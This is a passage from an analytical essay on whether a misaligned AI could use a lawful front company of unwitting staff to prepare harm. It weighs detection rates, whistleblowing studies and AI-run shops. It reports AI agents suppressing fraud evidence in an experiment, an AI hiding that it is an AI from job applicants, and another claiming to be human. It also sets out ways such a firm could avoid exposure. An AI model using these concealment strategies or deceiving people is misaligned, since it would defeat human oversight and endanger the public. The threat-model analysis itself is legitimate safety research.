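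The reply therefore shows that a limit exists for any q above zero, but not that the limit is low. Even a limit of 2,000 would allow an enterprise far larger than the bookmakers Reuter studied.

### The price of legitimacy

The illegal firms Reuter studied kept few records and so could not borrow from strangers. A lawful firm can borrow and grow because it keeps books, but those books are also available as evidence to anyone entitled to inspect them.

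A growing firm can't easily avoid this exchange. Kleven and colleagues point out that a small family business may be able to deal in cash and write little down, but a larger firm needs accurate records to measure its profits, track wages, plan production, and obtain insurance and finance. They conclude that the cost of staying off the books becomes prohibitive for modern firms. The firm therefore depends most on its records when it is large, which is also when, according to the argument for unwitting employees, it has escaped the criminal ceiling.

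Other people also hold copies of much of what the firm records. Where employers and employees both report wages, a mismatch leads to an audit, so any one of a firm's 2,000 employees could contradict its payroll. Under a value-added tax, the buyer and the seller both report a sale. In a Chilean experiment by the economist Dina Pomeranz, which Kleven and colleagues cite, the threat of an audit had much less effect on transactions that both sides reported, apparently because the double reporting was already deterring evasion. They also cite American figures that show people evading tax on 56% of personal income when nobody else reports it, and on less than 5% when somebody does.

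The firm also has contracts that others expect it to perform, and its filings name officers whom an investigator can question. An officer who signed accounts he had reason to doubt may count as wilfully blind, which gives him the same incentive to cooperate as an accomplice.

These controls mostly work by comparing one figure with another. They can detect tax evasion because an evading firm reports less than it earned. A firm with a hidden purpose may have no such discrepancy. It could pay every wage and tax and describe each purchase accurately while pursuing an aim that tax returns don't cover. The drop in evasion from 56% to 5% is therefore strong evidence that inspection finds unreported income, but much weaker evidence that it would reveal what a firm is really for.

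Inspection also depends on honest records, and in a firm run by an AI, the AI would keep the records. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told AI agents in a simulated company to maximise its profit and gave them a chance to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime. They suppressed it in most instances, and a majority of the 16 models tested did so. The experiment tested whether the models were willing to hide evidence, but not whether this would fool an outside investigator, who could still get a copy of a deleted invoice from the supplier.

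The names on a company's filings also may not reveal who controls it. LoPucki found in 2018 that states often registered companies without ever learning who controlled them.

Trading secrecy for inspection is therefore a disadvantage for any firm that has to falsify its books, for instance to hide where its money came from or went. For a firm with honest books, it is a disadvantage only if somebody looks beyond the figures and asks what the business is for.

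### The commercial limit

Another objection is that the argument changes the subject, because a firm that does only lawful work is not a criminal enterprise, even if an AI with bad intentions runs it. Its employees have no crime to report, so the ceiling on criminal scale does not apply. Competition and the competence of its management limit its size, as they do for any other business.

These limits differ between industries. Reuter contrasts metal stamping, which has many small specialised firms, with aluminium, which has a few very large ones. In some industries the cost of each additional unit keeps falling as a firm grows, while in others it starts to rise when the firm is still small compared with the market. An AI that entered metal stamping would face the same costs as its competitors unless it could manage people or machines more cheaply. Whether AI systems can do that has to be judged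 from their commercial record.

A firm that pursued a second purpose would also be at a disadvantage in a competitive market, because it could not raise its prices to cover the expense without losing customers to its rivals. Suppose a firm earns a 5% profit on its sales and wages make up 60% of its costs. If it diverts a tenth of its employees' time to a hidden project that earns nothing, the diverted wages come to 5.7% of sales, and the firm makes a loss. A more profitable firm could afford the project, but it would still grow more slowly than a rival that reinvested the money.

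The limit on criminal scale applies again at the first unlawful step, when the AI needs either people who know what they are doing or a way to make the step look lawful. On this view, the thousand unwitting employees who came before do not raise the limit, because they add only money and premises to the AI's capacity for crime.

Some people think commerce could discipline AIs. Arbel (2026) proposes "A-corps", companies that AIs run and humans own. These companies would hold the computing power and other resources that the AIs need, which would give the AIs a reason to share control only with other AIs that have the same goals. The companies would then respond rationally to legal incentives such as liability. LoPucki is more pessimistic and thinks that nobody can deter an algorithm from its goals, but he distinguishes those goals from the particular means it uses. The two views are therefore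 partly compatible, because an AI might avoid a particular crime to protect its assets while still pursuing the same goal. Arbel's proposal depends on a human owner whom the law can identify, and a misaligned AI might avoid having one.

Others doubt that an AI would make companies much worse than they are. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?*, a response to LoPucki, argues that human-run corporations already show much of the behaviour he fears. They pursue their own interests without remorse and do not die. It adds that probably no government is willing to prosecute the people nominally in charge of firms that commit crimes, and that the immunity LoPucki predicts for algorithms therefore largely exists already.

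If that is right, an AI in charge of a company adds less danger than LoPucki supposes. But this is not very reassuring, because it also implies that the threat of prison, which LoPucki counts as a restraint on human controllers, is weak in large companies. Harm on a corporate scale would then need neither an AI nor unwitting employees. A more modest reading is that governments prosecute corporate crime too rarely, but executives still fear prison enough to avoid the worst acts, while an AI would have no such fear.

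A more basic weakness of the commercial limit is that lawful activity can prepare for harm or cause it. LoPucki notes that a company's rights in the United States include privacy, free speech and spending on political campaigns. A misaligned AI could use a large lawful firm to collect money and influence for years, and leave any crime until the end. The crime itself might need few people and little time. Five accomplices, each with a yearly p of 2%, have a 99% chance of keeping a secret for a month. The criminal ceiling would return, as the reply predicts, but too late to prevent the harm.

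Every step may also look lawful to the person who takes it. Krook gives the example of a terrorist attack whose preparations are ordinary, legal purchases and bookings, each made by a different hired worker. The attack itself is harder to pass off as an errand, so the example shows that an AI could disguise the preparation for a crime more easily than the final act.

### Where the disagreement is factual

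The two views differ on four factual questions. The first is what employees notice and report, since a q of 0.05% puts the ceiling at about 2,000 people and a q of 0.0005% puts it at 200,000. The second is how large a business an AI can manage before competition or its own mistakes stop it. The third is whether banks, auditors and company registrars can tell what a firm is for, or only whether its figures agree. The fourth is which parts of a harmful plan an AI can disguise as lawful work.

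## Whether employees notice and report

A 0.05% yearly chance that an unwitting employee exposes a plan is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate in a company with a hidden purpose. Related evidence comes from large groups of people who worked without knowing what their work was for, and from studies of how ordinary corporate fraud comes to light. Both suggest that employees often notice odd things, but that what they notice seldom reaches anyone who can act on it.

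### Operations with a state behind them

The largest example by far is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and, according to the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project*, more than 500,000 over five years. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women, most of them just out of high school, watched meters and dials on machines that separated uranium isotopes, without knowing what the machines were for. The senior officers and leading scientists knew the project's purpose, but many of the others learned it from the radio when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The government chose to reveal the secret then, after keeping it for about three years.

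Workers did talk during those years. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) quotes a declassified official history, according to which counterintelligence agents handled over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been slips of the tongue or pen. The Atomic Heritage Foundation dates these investigations to after September 1943. If they fell within the last two years of the war, there was roughly one leak a year for every 170 people on the payroll at its peak. That rate is more than ten times the illustrative 0.05%, but none of these leaks ended the secrecy.

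One of the most serious disclosures was a wartime story in a Cleveland newspaper, which the historian Alex Wellerstein described to WQXR, a New York radio station. The story repeated local rumours about a secret site, including one that the people there were working on explosives, perhaps a single big one, which was very close to the truth. Neither Germany nor Japan seems to have noticed. "All the pieces were out there", Wellerstein said, but somebody had to put them together, and Axis intelligence in America was not good enough. The Soviet Union did learn the secret, but its most valuable informants were people who understood the work, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

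The Manhattan Project could survive so many leaks because the authorities were protecting it. The Atomic Heritage Foundation describes passes, billboards and a propaganda campaign against "loose talk", and investigators disciplined staff for more than 1,200 violations of the rules on classified material. A worker who took a suspicion to the police would have been taking it to authorities on the project's side. A misaligned AI's company would have no such protection. The project is therefore evidence that a huge workforce can remain ignorant, but only weak evidence that a private firm could survive the same amount of talk.

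The front companies behind the exploding pagers also had a state's backing, but that state could protect them only at home. In September 2024, pagers and walkie-talkies belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, blew up in two waves, killing over 40 people and injuring about 3,000, according to L'Orient Today's *How rigged devices and front companies sparked deadly explosions in Lebanon*. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company with about 40 employees, which had licensed its name to BAC Consulting in Budapest. BAC was a front for Israeli intelligence. Gold Apollo's founder, Hsu Ching-Kuang, told reporters that the two companies had worked together for about three years and that he had met BAC's chief only on video calls, Fortune (2024) reported. A former agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, later confirmed in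 an interview covered by Fortune (2024) that shell companies had tricked Gold Apollo into the partnership.

The people who built the explosive pagers knew what they were making, and the number of unwitting people was small. It probably included Gold Apollo's staff and some of the people at the intermediary companies. DW cites reports of at least two shell companies besides BAC, and of a firm in Bulgaria that supplied the pagers. Taha, a reporter for the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI, wrote that according to preliminary investigations, many of the individuals named in the case may not have known about the plot. BAC also had ordinary customers, and intelligence officers cited by Israel Hayom (2024) said it made normal pagers for them and produced the explosive ones separately. Kataeb's *Israeli Shell Company Behind Explosive Pager Attack on Hezbollah* reported a different account from the Hungarian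 government, which said that BAC was only a trading intermediary and that the devices had never been in Hungary.

Gold Apollo did have a warning sign. Hsu said after the attack that BAC had paid through a Middle Eastern bank account, which The Week (2024) noted was odd for a company based in Budapest. But an unusual bank account has many innocent explanations, and a supplier that is getting paid has little reason to look for a suspicious one. The operation ended when Israel set off the devices.

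The most recent case involves AI, though only as a tool. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts of Russian operatives who ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in the region. The operatives apparently controlled it through an invented person and recruited local people to do its research. OpenAI said the evidence suggested that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The employees interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith, and much of what the centre published was their own original work. The operatives did the forgery themselves, using ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

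Neither Antoniuk nor NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) gives the number of employees or how long they worked there. Some of the story rests on memos that the operatives wrote for their superiors, and NPR reports that they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. The operatives wrote the memos with ChatGPT, where OpenAI's investigators could find them. By monitoring its own product, OpenAI discovered an operation that the researchers on the payroll apparently had not noticed. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that the operatives had used AI as a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught".

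### Madoff's firm

Bernard Madoff's fraud lasted at least fifteen years without a state to protect it. His New York firm had roughly 200 employees, most of whom worked in a genuine share-trading business. On a separate floor, a small staff produced false statements for clients whose money he claimed to be investing. Madoff said the fraud began in the early 1990s, and prosecutors thought it was older. It ended in December 2008 because clients were asking for more money than he had left. He confessed to his two sons, who worked on the trading side and always denied having known about the fraud. They reported him through a lawyer, and the FBI arrested him the next morning.

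The secret had survived for many years in a building full of people who did not know it, but lasted only about a day after two of them found out. The sons may not be typical, since they had a great deal to lose by keeping quiet. But the contrast fits the idea that a person who learns of a crime outright is much more likely to expose it than one who merely works nearby.

In 2014 a jury convicted five former employees of Madoff's firm who had argued that he deceived them too. They had worked on the fraudulent side of the business, some of them for decades, and the jury did not believe they could have done that work without knowing about the fraud. Counting such employees as unwitting underestimates how many people in a criminal enterprise could bargain with a prosecutor.

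In three of these four cases, the unwitting staff made the operation look legitimate, while people who knew did the incriminating work. The traders made Madoff look like a successful broker, Gold Apollo supplied a trusted brand, and the Latin American researchers wrote honest reports. Oak Ridge was the only case where unwitting workers did the central work, probably because turning a dial to separate uranium looks much like turning a dial for any other purpose.

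No employee's suspicion exposed any of these operations. But we know about them only because they came out in some other way, so they are a poor sample. The sample leaves out operations that are still secret, which makes secrecy look harder to keep than it is. It also leaves out any front company whose bookkeeper went to the police in the first month, because that company would never have become large or famous, and this omission makes secrecy look easier than it is. The cases show that a large unwitting workforce is possible, but we can't tell from them how often one would stay unwitting.

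### Lawful helpers in a drug network

A study of an ordinary criminal enterprise avoids part of this problem because it covers everyone investigators found in the network, not just a famous deception. In *Legitimate Strengths in Criminal Networks*, Morselli and Giguere (2006) examined a network run from Montreal that imported hashish and cocaine. Their data came mostly from evidence at the participants' trials, which followed a two-year investigation. They distinguished 82 traffickers, who planned, coordinated or moved the drugs, from 28 people with lawful occupations who did none of these things. The 28 invested or managed money, supplied equipment and transport, passed on messages and provided business fronts.

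Most of the 28 were marginal. A few were critical because they brought other people, including traffickers, into the network and directed relationships between its members. One financial investor was important enough to receive one of the more severe sentences.

Having a lawful job does not show that these people were unaware, and the study did not set out to measure what they knew. The charges suggest that several knew a good deal. Prosecutors charged 22 participants, including six of the 28 people in the lawful group. That is 21%, against 20% of the traffickers, so a respectable occupation gave no visible protection. The investor and the recruiters could hardly have played their parts without understanding them. If the pattern is general, an enterprise can fairly easily find lawful people for its minor jobs, but the ones it most depends on tend to become accomplices.

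### How corporate fraud comes to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employee tips therefore exposed about a quarter of all cases, typically after the fraud had been running for a year.

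These figures cover occupational fraud, in which someone enriches himself at his employer's expense, so they don't show that employees would be a strong safeguard against a front company. An employee who reports a colleague for stealing is helping the boss, but in a front company the boss is the offender. In ACFE's data, frauds lasted longer when the offender was more senior, with a median of 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers, and 23 for owners and executives. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel went most often to their direct supervisor, in 32% of cases. In a company that a misaligned AI controlled, that supervisor might be the AI or someone who passed reports up to it.

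The sample also includes only frauds that somebody found and referred to an investigator, so it can show how those frauds were discovered but not what share of all frauds employees detect.

Research on fraud by companies themselves is closer to the case of a dishonest boss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits, filtered out the frivolous ones, and read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out whose actions first led to its exposure. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. At the energy company Enron, for example, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive who became famous for her warnings.

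Employees exposed 17% of the fraud cases, more than any official watchdog. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, 7%. The employees' true share may be higher, because a journalist who broke a story might have had a secret tip from inside. Even so, employees usually did not expose the fraud, although Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds, if any, are possible without several employees knowing. They add that most of those who know are not accomplices.

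Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made any fraud already under way at those companies more likely to surface. The researchers compared detection with and without this scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. They also estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a range of 7% to 14%. Since even extra scrutiny misses some frauds, the hidden share could be larger.

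The estimate defines fraud broadly. Zingales told Fortune (2023) that the term covers major episodes of misgovernance that cost a company a lot of money, and most American cases settle, so no court decides whether anyone intended to deceive. Some of the hidden two thirds may therefore be negligence that employees did not recognise as wrong. But if several people know about a typical fraud and most frauds stay hidden, many employees know about wrongdoing and never expose it.

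### Which employees see enough to suspect

Dyck and colleagues attribute the employees' advantage to what employees learn in their normal work. A short seller, who profits when a share price falls, has to search for signs of fraud, whereas a payroll clerk may come across them while doing the payroll. But this advantage is very uneven within a company, because employees can suspect a hidden purpose only if they see something in their own work that the stated purpose does not explain.

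Finance staff probably see the most. Someone who pays the invoices knows what the firm buys and from whom, and might wonder why a parcel company needs a particular supplier or why a customer pays from an unexpected country. Gold Apollo had an oddity of this kind. Compliance officers, who check that a firm obeys the law, have to ask who owns the business and its customers, and are expected to be suspicious. Logistics staff may see less of the money, but they know what goes where, and can compare a label with the weight of a box, or an address with the kind of business that is supposed to be there.

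A cleaner, a call handler or a driver with a fixed route sees much less, as did the women at Oak Ridge. They may still notice that a colleague is nervous or that one room is always locked. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign. Such signs are less useful for detecting an AI, which does not live beyond its means or avoid its coworkers, though its human accomplices might.

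Engineers and technicians can also recognise a product that is not what it should be. Hsu said that the chips in the exploded pagers were not the ones his company used. A manufacturer could easily see this, but only after the explosions had exposed the insides. Before then, the explosive had gone undetected for months, according to a security source cited in ASIS International's *Exploding Pager Attack Puts Spotlight on Tampering Along the Supply Chain*. Recognising such a product therefore takes both expertise and access to the product, and ordinary jobs do not always provide both.

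### Why suspicion often goes unreported

Reporting often damages the career of the person who does it. Of the whistleblowers whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said that they were fired, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many had to move to another industry and often to another town. A lawyer for one whistleblower who had exposed problems at the copier company Xerox said that his client would never get another job in corporate America. These people had decided that speaking was worth it, so those who kept quiet may have expected even worse.

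Rewards for reporting fraud are small outside a few industries. American law lets a person who reveals a fraud against the government collect 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. Three such cases in Dyck and colleagues' sample had already settled, and the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. In healthcare, where the government is a major customer, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues checked whether regulation or flatter management could explain the gap, but it remained.

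Without such a law, information about a fraud is hard to sell. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, took what he knew to a short seller, a newspaper, a law firm and the government, and got only a small consulting contract. An employee who suspects a front company would usually be in Beatty's position, because a company that pays its taxes and sells nothing to the state has taken no public money for a whistleblower to share.

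Many people therefore leave. Dyck and colleagues say that the best way for an employee to protect his reputation is to change jobs quickly and say nothing. For a front company, this is much better than a report, because it no longer employs the person who suspects it. He may still mention his suspicion to an investigator years later, but only if asked.

Dyck and colleagues found fewer employee whistleblowers in industries with more layers of management, where staff are less likely to see what executives do. ACFE found that frauds lasted a median of 11 months in organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel, and 17 months in those without one. Organisations that set up hotlines may also be better managed, so the channel may not explain the whole difference. A channel that leads only to management would be little help if management were the problem. Legal protection from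 dismissal seems to help less than one might hope, since Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law of 2002, made employees more willing to speak up.

Doubt is probably the most common reason employees don't report, though it rarely shows up in the data. An employee who sees an odd delivery can't be sure that anything is wrong, as he could if he saw a forged signature. He has to either assume there is an ordinary explanation, which is nearly always correct, or make an accusation that could get him fired.

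### Staff who see no fraud in their own work

The whistleblowers in these studies reported frauds in which somebody had taken money, inflated a profit or billed for work that nobody did, and a false record usually existed. In ACFE's sample, only 11% of frauds involved no attempt at concealment, and 39% involved forged paper documents. An unwitting employee in a firm with honest books would have to infer a criminal purpose from lawful acts, which is much harder than spotting a false record.

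His motives would also differ. Fear of legal liability seems to have motivated 35% of the employee whistleblowers whom Dyck and colleagues studied, but an unwitting employee has no such fear until he starts to suspect something. A grievance is a more likely motive for him. Of the cases with a named whistleblower, 29% also involved a lawsuit over wrongful dismissal, and a front company will dismiss people like any other employer. But an angry former employee can only report what he saw, and few detectives would be interested in a report that the company shipped a lot of boxes to a warehouse.

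Other differences from accounting fraud could make employees more likely to notice and report a misaligned AI's crimes. Accounting fraud harms shareholders, whom most employees never meet. Staff who suspected a plan to hurt people might be far more willing to report it, and the police would be more willing to listen. Employees may also watch an AI manager more closely than a human one, depending on how they feel about working for it.

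If a third of corporate frauds come out, and employees expose 17% of those, then employees expose about 6% of all frauds. Suppose, only for illustration, that a typical fraud lasts two years at a firm with 5,000 employees. Each employee then has a yearly chance of roughly 6 in a million of exposing it. With that rate, the formula for a plan's survival would give a ceiling of about 170,000 people, far above the 2,000 it gives with a rate of 0.05%. If a firm's records contain nothing false, the ceiling might be even higher, at least counting only exposure by its own staff.

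The average covers jobs with very different chances of exposing fraud. If only 50 of the 5,000 employees could see the fraud, each of them had about a 0.06% chance per year of exposing it, and the other 4,950 had none. The risk of exposure then depends on how many people are in jobs where they could see it, and total headcount matters only because a bigger company usually needs more of these people. An AI might do much of the finance work itself, which would remove some of the best-placed witnesses, but customers and vendors would still see what the firm bought, what it delivered and which bank account the money came from. They gave about a third of the tips in ACFE's survey.

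## Whether an AI can run a firm with human staff

To use a company of unwitting employees, the AI would also have to be capable of running it. It would have to find staff, keep them working for months or years and earn enough to pay them, without relying on a human deputy who might work out what the firm was for. In 2018, LoPucki could only guess whether an AI could do this, based on programs that won games. AIs now run a few real businesses, all small and recent. The best documented were set up by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents (models that use tools such as email, a phone line and a browser to carry out tasks). Andon Labs ran them openly and with no hidden purpose, so they are evidence about how well an AI manages people, but not about whether it could keep them deceived.

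### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in the Cow Hollow district. It put an agent called Luna in charge of the premises, with a budget of $100,000, a company card and a connection to the internet. Luna's task was to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games. Luna runs it through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, but customers have to pick up a telephone and talk to Luna to buy anything.

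Luna has made sales but no profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who visited in September and found that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. That is a loss of about $8,000 a month, although opening costs must account for some of it. Profit was the only goal the founders set, although they had told reporters in April that they did not expect the shop to be lucrative (SFist, 2026).

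Some of Luna's mistakes would have embarrassed a new human manager. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. It tried to hire a painter who lived in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with a location menu. Two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs in June while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty wasn't authorized to take any form of payment. They exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

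A hidden purpose would make such losses harder to sustain. If a firm of 1,000 people lost as much per employee as a shop with three, it would lose roughly $30 million a year before spending anything on its secret project. A misaligned AI could cover the loss with other income, but would then have to explain to a bank or an auditor where the money came from. The commercial limit would therefore keep a firm run as badly as Andon Market well below the size at which the risk of exposure mattered.

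### Recruiting people

Luna was much better at finding staff than at making money. It posted the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reported that Luna hired two full-time workers. By August it had hired three people in all, according to Pirate Wires, which interviewed one of them.

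Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. The Next Web quotes its explanation that putting this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". According to *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, daily.dev's summary of Andon Labs' launch post, Luna kept quiet when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring. An AI may therefore withhold what it is from recruits for an ordinary commercial reason, without any hidden plan.

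Luna was probably right that some people would have walked away. In a survey that Fortune (2026) covered, about 38% of job candidates had abandoned an application over an AI interview, and a further 12% expected to do so if they faced one. They were applying to human employers who used AI to screen them, so the share who would refuse to work for an AI boss might be higher. Losing half the applicants matters little to an employer who wants a few shop assistants, but one who wants a thousand staff would have to advertise much more widely and would leave many disappointed people who might talk. Fortune quotes a warning that candidates describe bad AI interviews to their friends and on social media. The overall risk of exposure could still rise or fall, because the people who drop out are probably the more suspicious ones.

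These results show that an AI can recruit people who don't yet know that an AI is recruiting them, but not that they would stay unaware. Luna's staff soon knew that their manager was an AI, and their formal employer was Andon Labs, a real company that they could look up. Luna also didn't have to lie about the work, because the job was the one it had advertised. The same would be true of most jobs in a front company.

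### Managing them for months

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. A human manager might do the same once. A dismissal in August 2026 is more revealing. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs said that this was, to its knowledge, the first time that "an AI boss has fired a human employee".

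Six days before hiring the employee, Luna wrote a staff handbook. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in *The Decoder*, it set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and dismissal for further lateness. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. It gave warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but took no action under the contract because it had forgotten the policy.

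*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems. The employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to stop because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

Andon Labs staff finally intervened, asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended a formal warning. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, someone at Andon Labs then told Luna that the employee had already received warnings, and after more prompting it agreed to a dismissal. Barmann writes that Luna went through the termination process and informed the staff, while The Next Web reports that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Both accounts may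 be true, since only the legal employer could end the contract. Luna then rushed to replace the employee and recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified.

Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. The company says it steps in only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Letting an employee open the shop an hour late is neither, so the humans helped more than their rule required, and the lateness might have continued without them.

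Andon Labs' other large experiment, a café in Stockholm, had similar trouble. It opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini model. According to Fortune, Mona posted job advertisements, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Willison (2026), quoting Andon Labs' post about the café, adds that the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf that customers could see.

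The café appears to be losing money, although the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* calls its first two weeks' sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,700) a boom. By early May it had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its starting budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

Workers disagree about what it is like to have an AI manager. Ynet reports that some at Andon Market called it "nauseating and disgusting". Felix, a clerk there, told *IEEE Spectrum* in an interview quoted by Slashdot that Luna was a "decent manager" and flexible about time off. But he also said it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI went through a checklist. When Luna tells him to look for something in the back room, he sometimes ignores the instruction to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly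 mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up.

A misaligned AI would have reason to worry about employees like Felix. When a manager makes frequent mistakes, its staff have to use their own judgement, and they need to understand the business to do that well. The baristas in Stockholm noticed which of Mona's orders made no sense and put them on display, and staff who do that might also notice signs of a hidden purpose. But staff who are used to mistakes, such as the order of 120 useless eggs, may ignore the next odd delivery. Either way, poor management makes it harder to assume that staff will do their own small task and notice nothing else.

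An AI can therefore manage a handful of people for several months, but so far only when the employees are patient and humans notice what it has forgotten. There is no comparable example of an AI running a large firm with several layers of management. Luna had trouble keeping track of one employee's lateness, although software could in principle send instructions to a thousand people as easily as to three.

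### How quickly the agents are improving

Luna and Mona ran on models that are no longer the best available. The Next Web says that Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8, so Andon Labs may have upgraded the model during the experiment. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Anthropic reported that Claudius was good at finding suppliers. For example, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products when somebody asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and it lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

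Andon Labs had similar results with seven vending machines at AI companies and related firms. Its agents made all the business decisions, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records no meaningful profit, even though people regularly intervened. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later manipulated another vending agent into giving away its entire stock.

For the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius got a better model, a customer database, inventory tools and payment links. It also got a second AI agent as its boss, which IntuitionLabs says was named Seymour Cash. The business expanded to San Francisco, New York and London, revenue rose and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. But according to The Next Web, Anthropic still found worrying naivety about contracts, security threats and impostors.

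That weakness matters for secrecy as well as profit. The formula for a plan's survival counts only the people who might expose it, but the AI could expose the plan itself, even if every employee was loyal and incurious. An AI that customers can talk into giving away stock might also be talked into explaining an odd payment to a curious employee. Luna, for instance, admitted to being an AI when applicants asked. An AI with something to hide might be more guarded, and a newer model is probably harder to fool.

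Progress on individual pieces of work has been much faster. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

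If a misaligned AI can do two fifths of such projects as well as a professional, it can do a good deal of a firm's design, writing or analysis without hiring anyone. A larger share of the firm's staff would then be in physical jobs like those at the shop and the café, and the firm would have fewer of the finance workers who are best placed to notice an odd payment.

The index tests freelance projects, though, which differ from management. Each project comes with a description of what the client wants and ends when the client has it. The agent does not have to deal with staff who turn up late or remember a rule that it wrote months earlier. According to TechFeed's summary, *The Decoder* attributes Luna's failure to the limits of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are weak at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting without a prompt. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3%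 makes it likely that newer agents are better at these things too, but it is unclear how much better. The published record of Andon Market runs only to September, before Fable 5.2 came out.

### Errands instead of jobs

An AI agent that manages people badly could avoid managing them by hiring strangers for single tasks. On RentAHuman, an agent posts a description of an errand and somebody does it, and the two need no further contact. The agent does not have to keep a rota, remember a staff handbook or notice when someone is repeatedly late. One-off errands are therefore the kind of human work that an AI can most easily organise now. Organising them is weak evidence that an AI could run a company, because errands leave out nearly everything that Luna found difficult.

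An AI cannot easily replace permanent employees with people hired for single errands. A full-time employee works perhaps 1,800 hours a year, so the AI would need 1,800 one-hour errands to match that. If a different person did each one, 1,800 people would see some part of the plan instead of one person. If an employee has a 0.05% chance of exposing the plan each year, the errands would be safer only if each carried a risk of less than about one in 3.6 million. The risk might be that low, since an errand reveals so little, but nobody has measured it.

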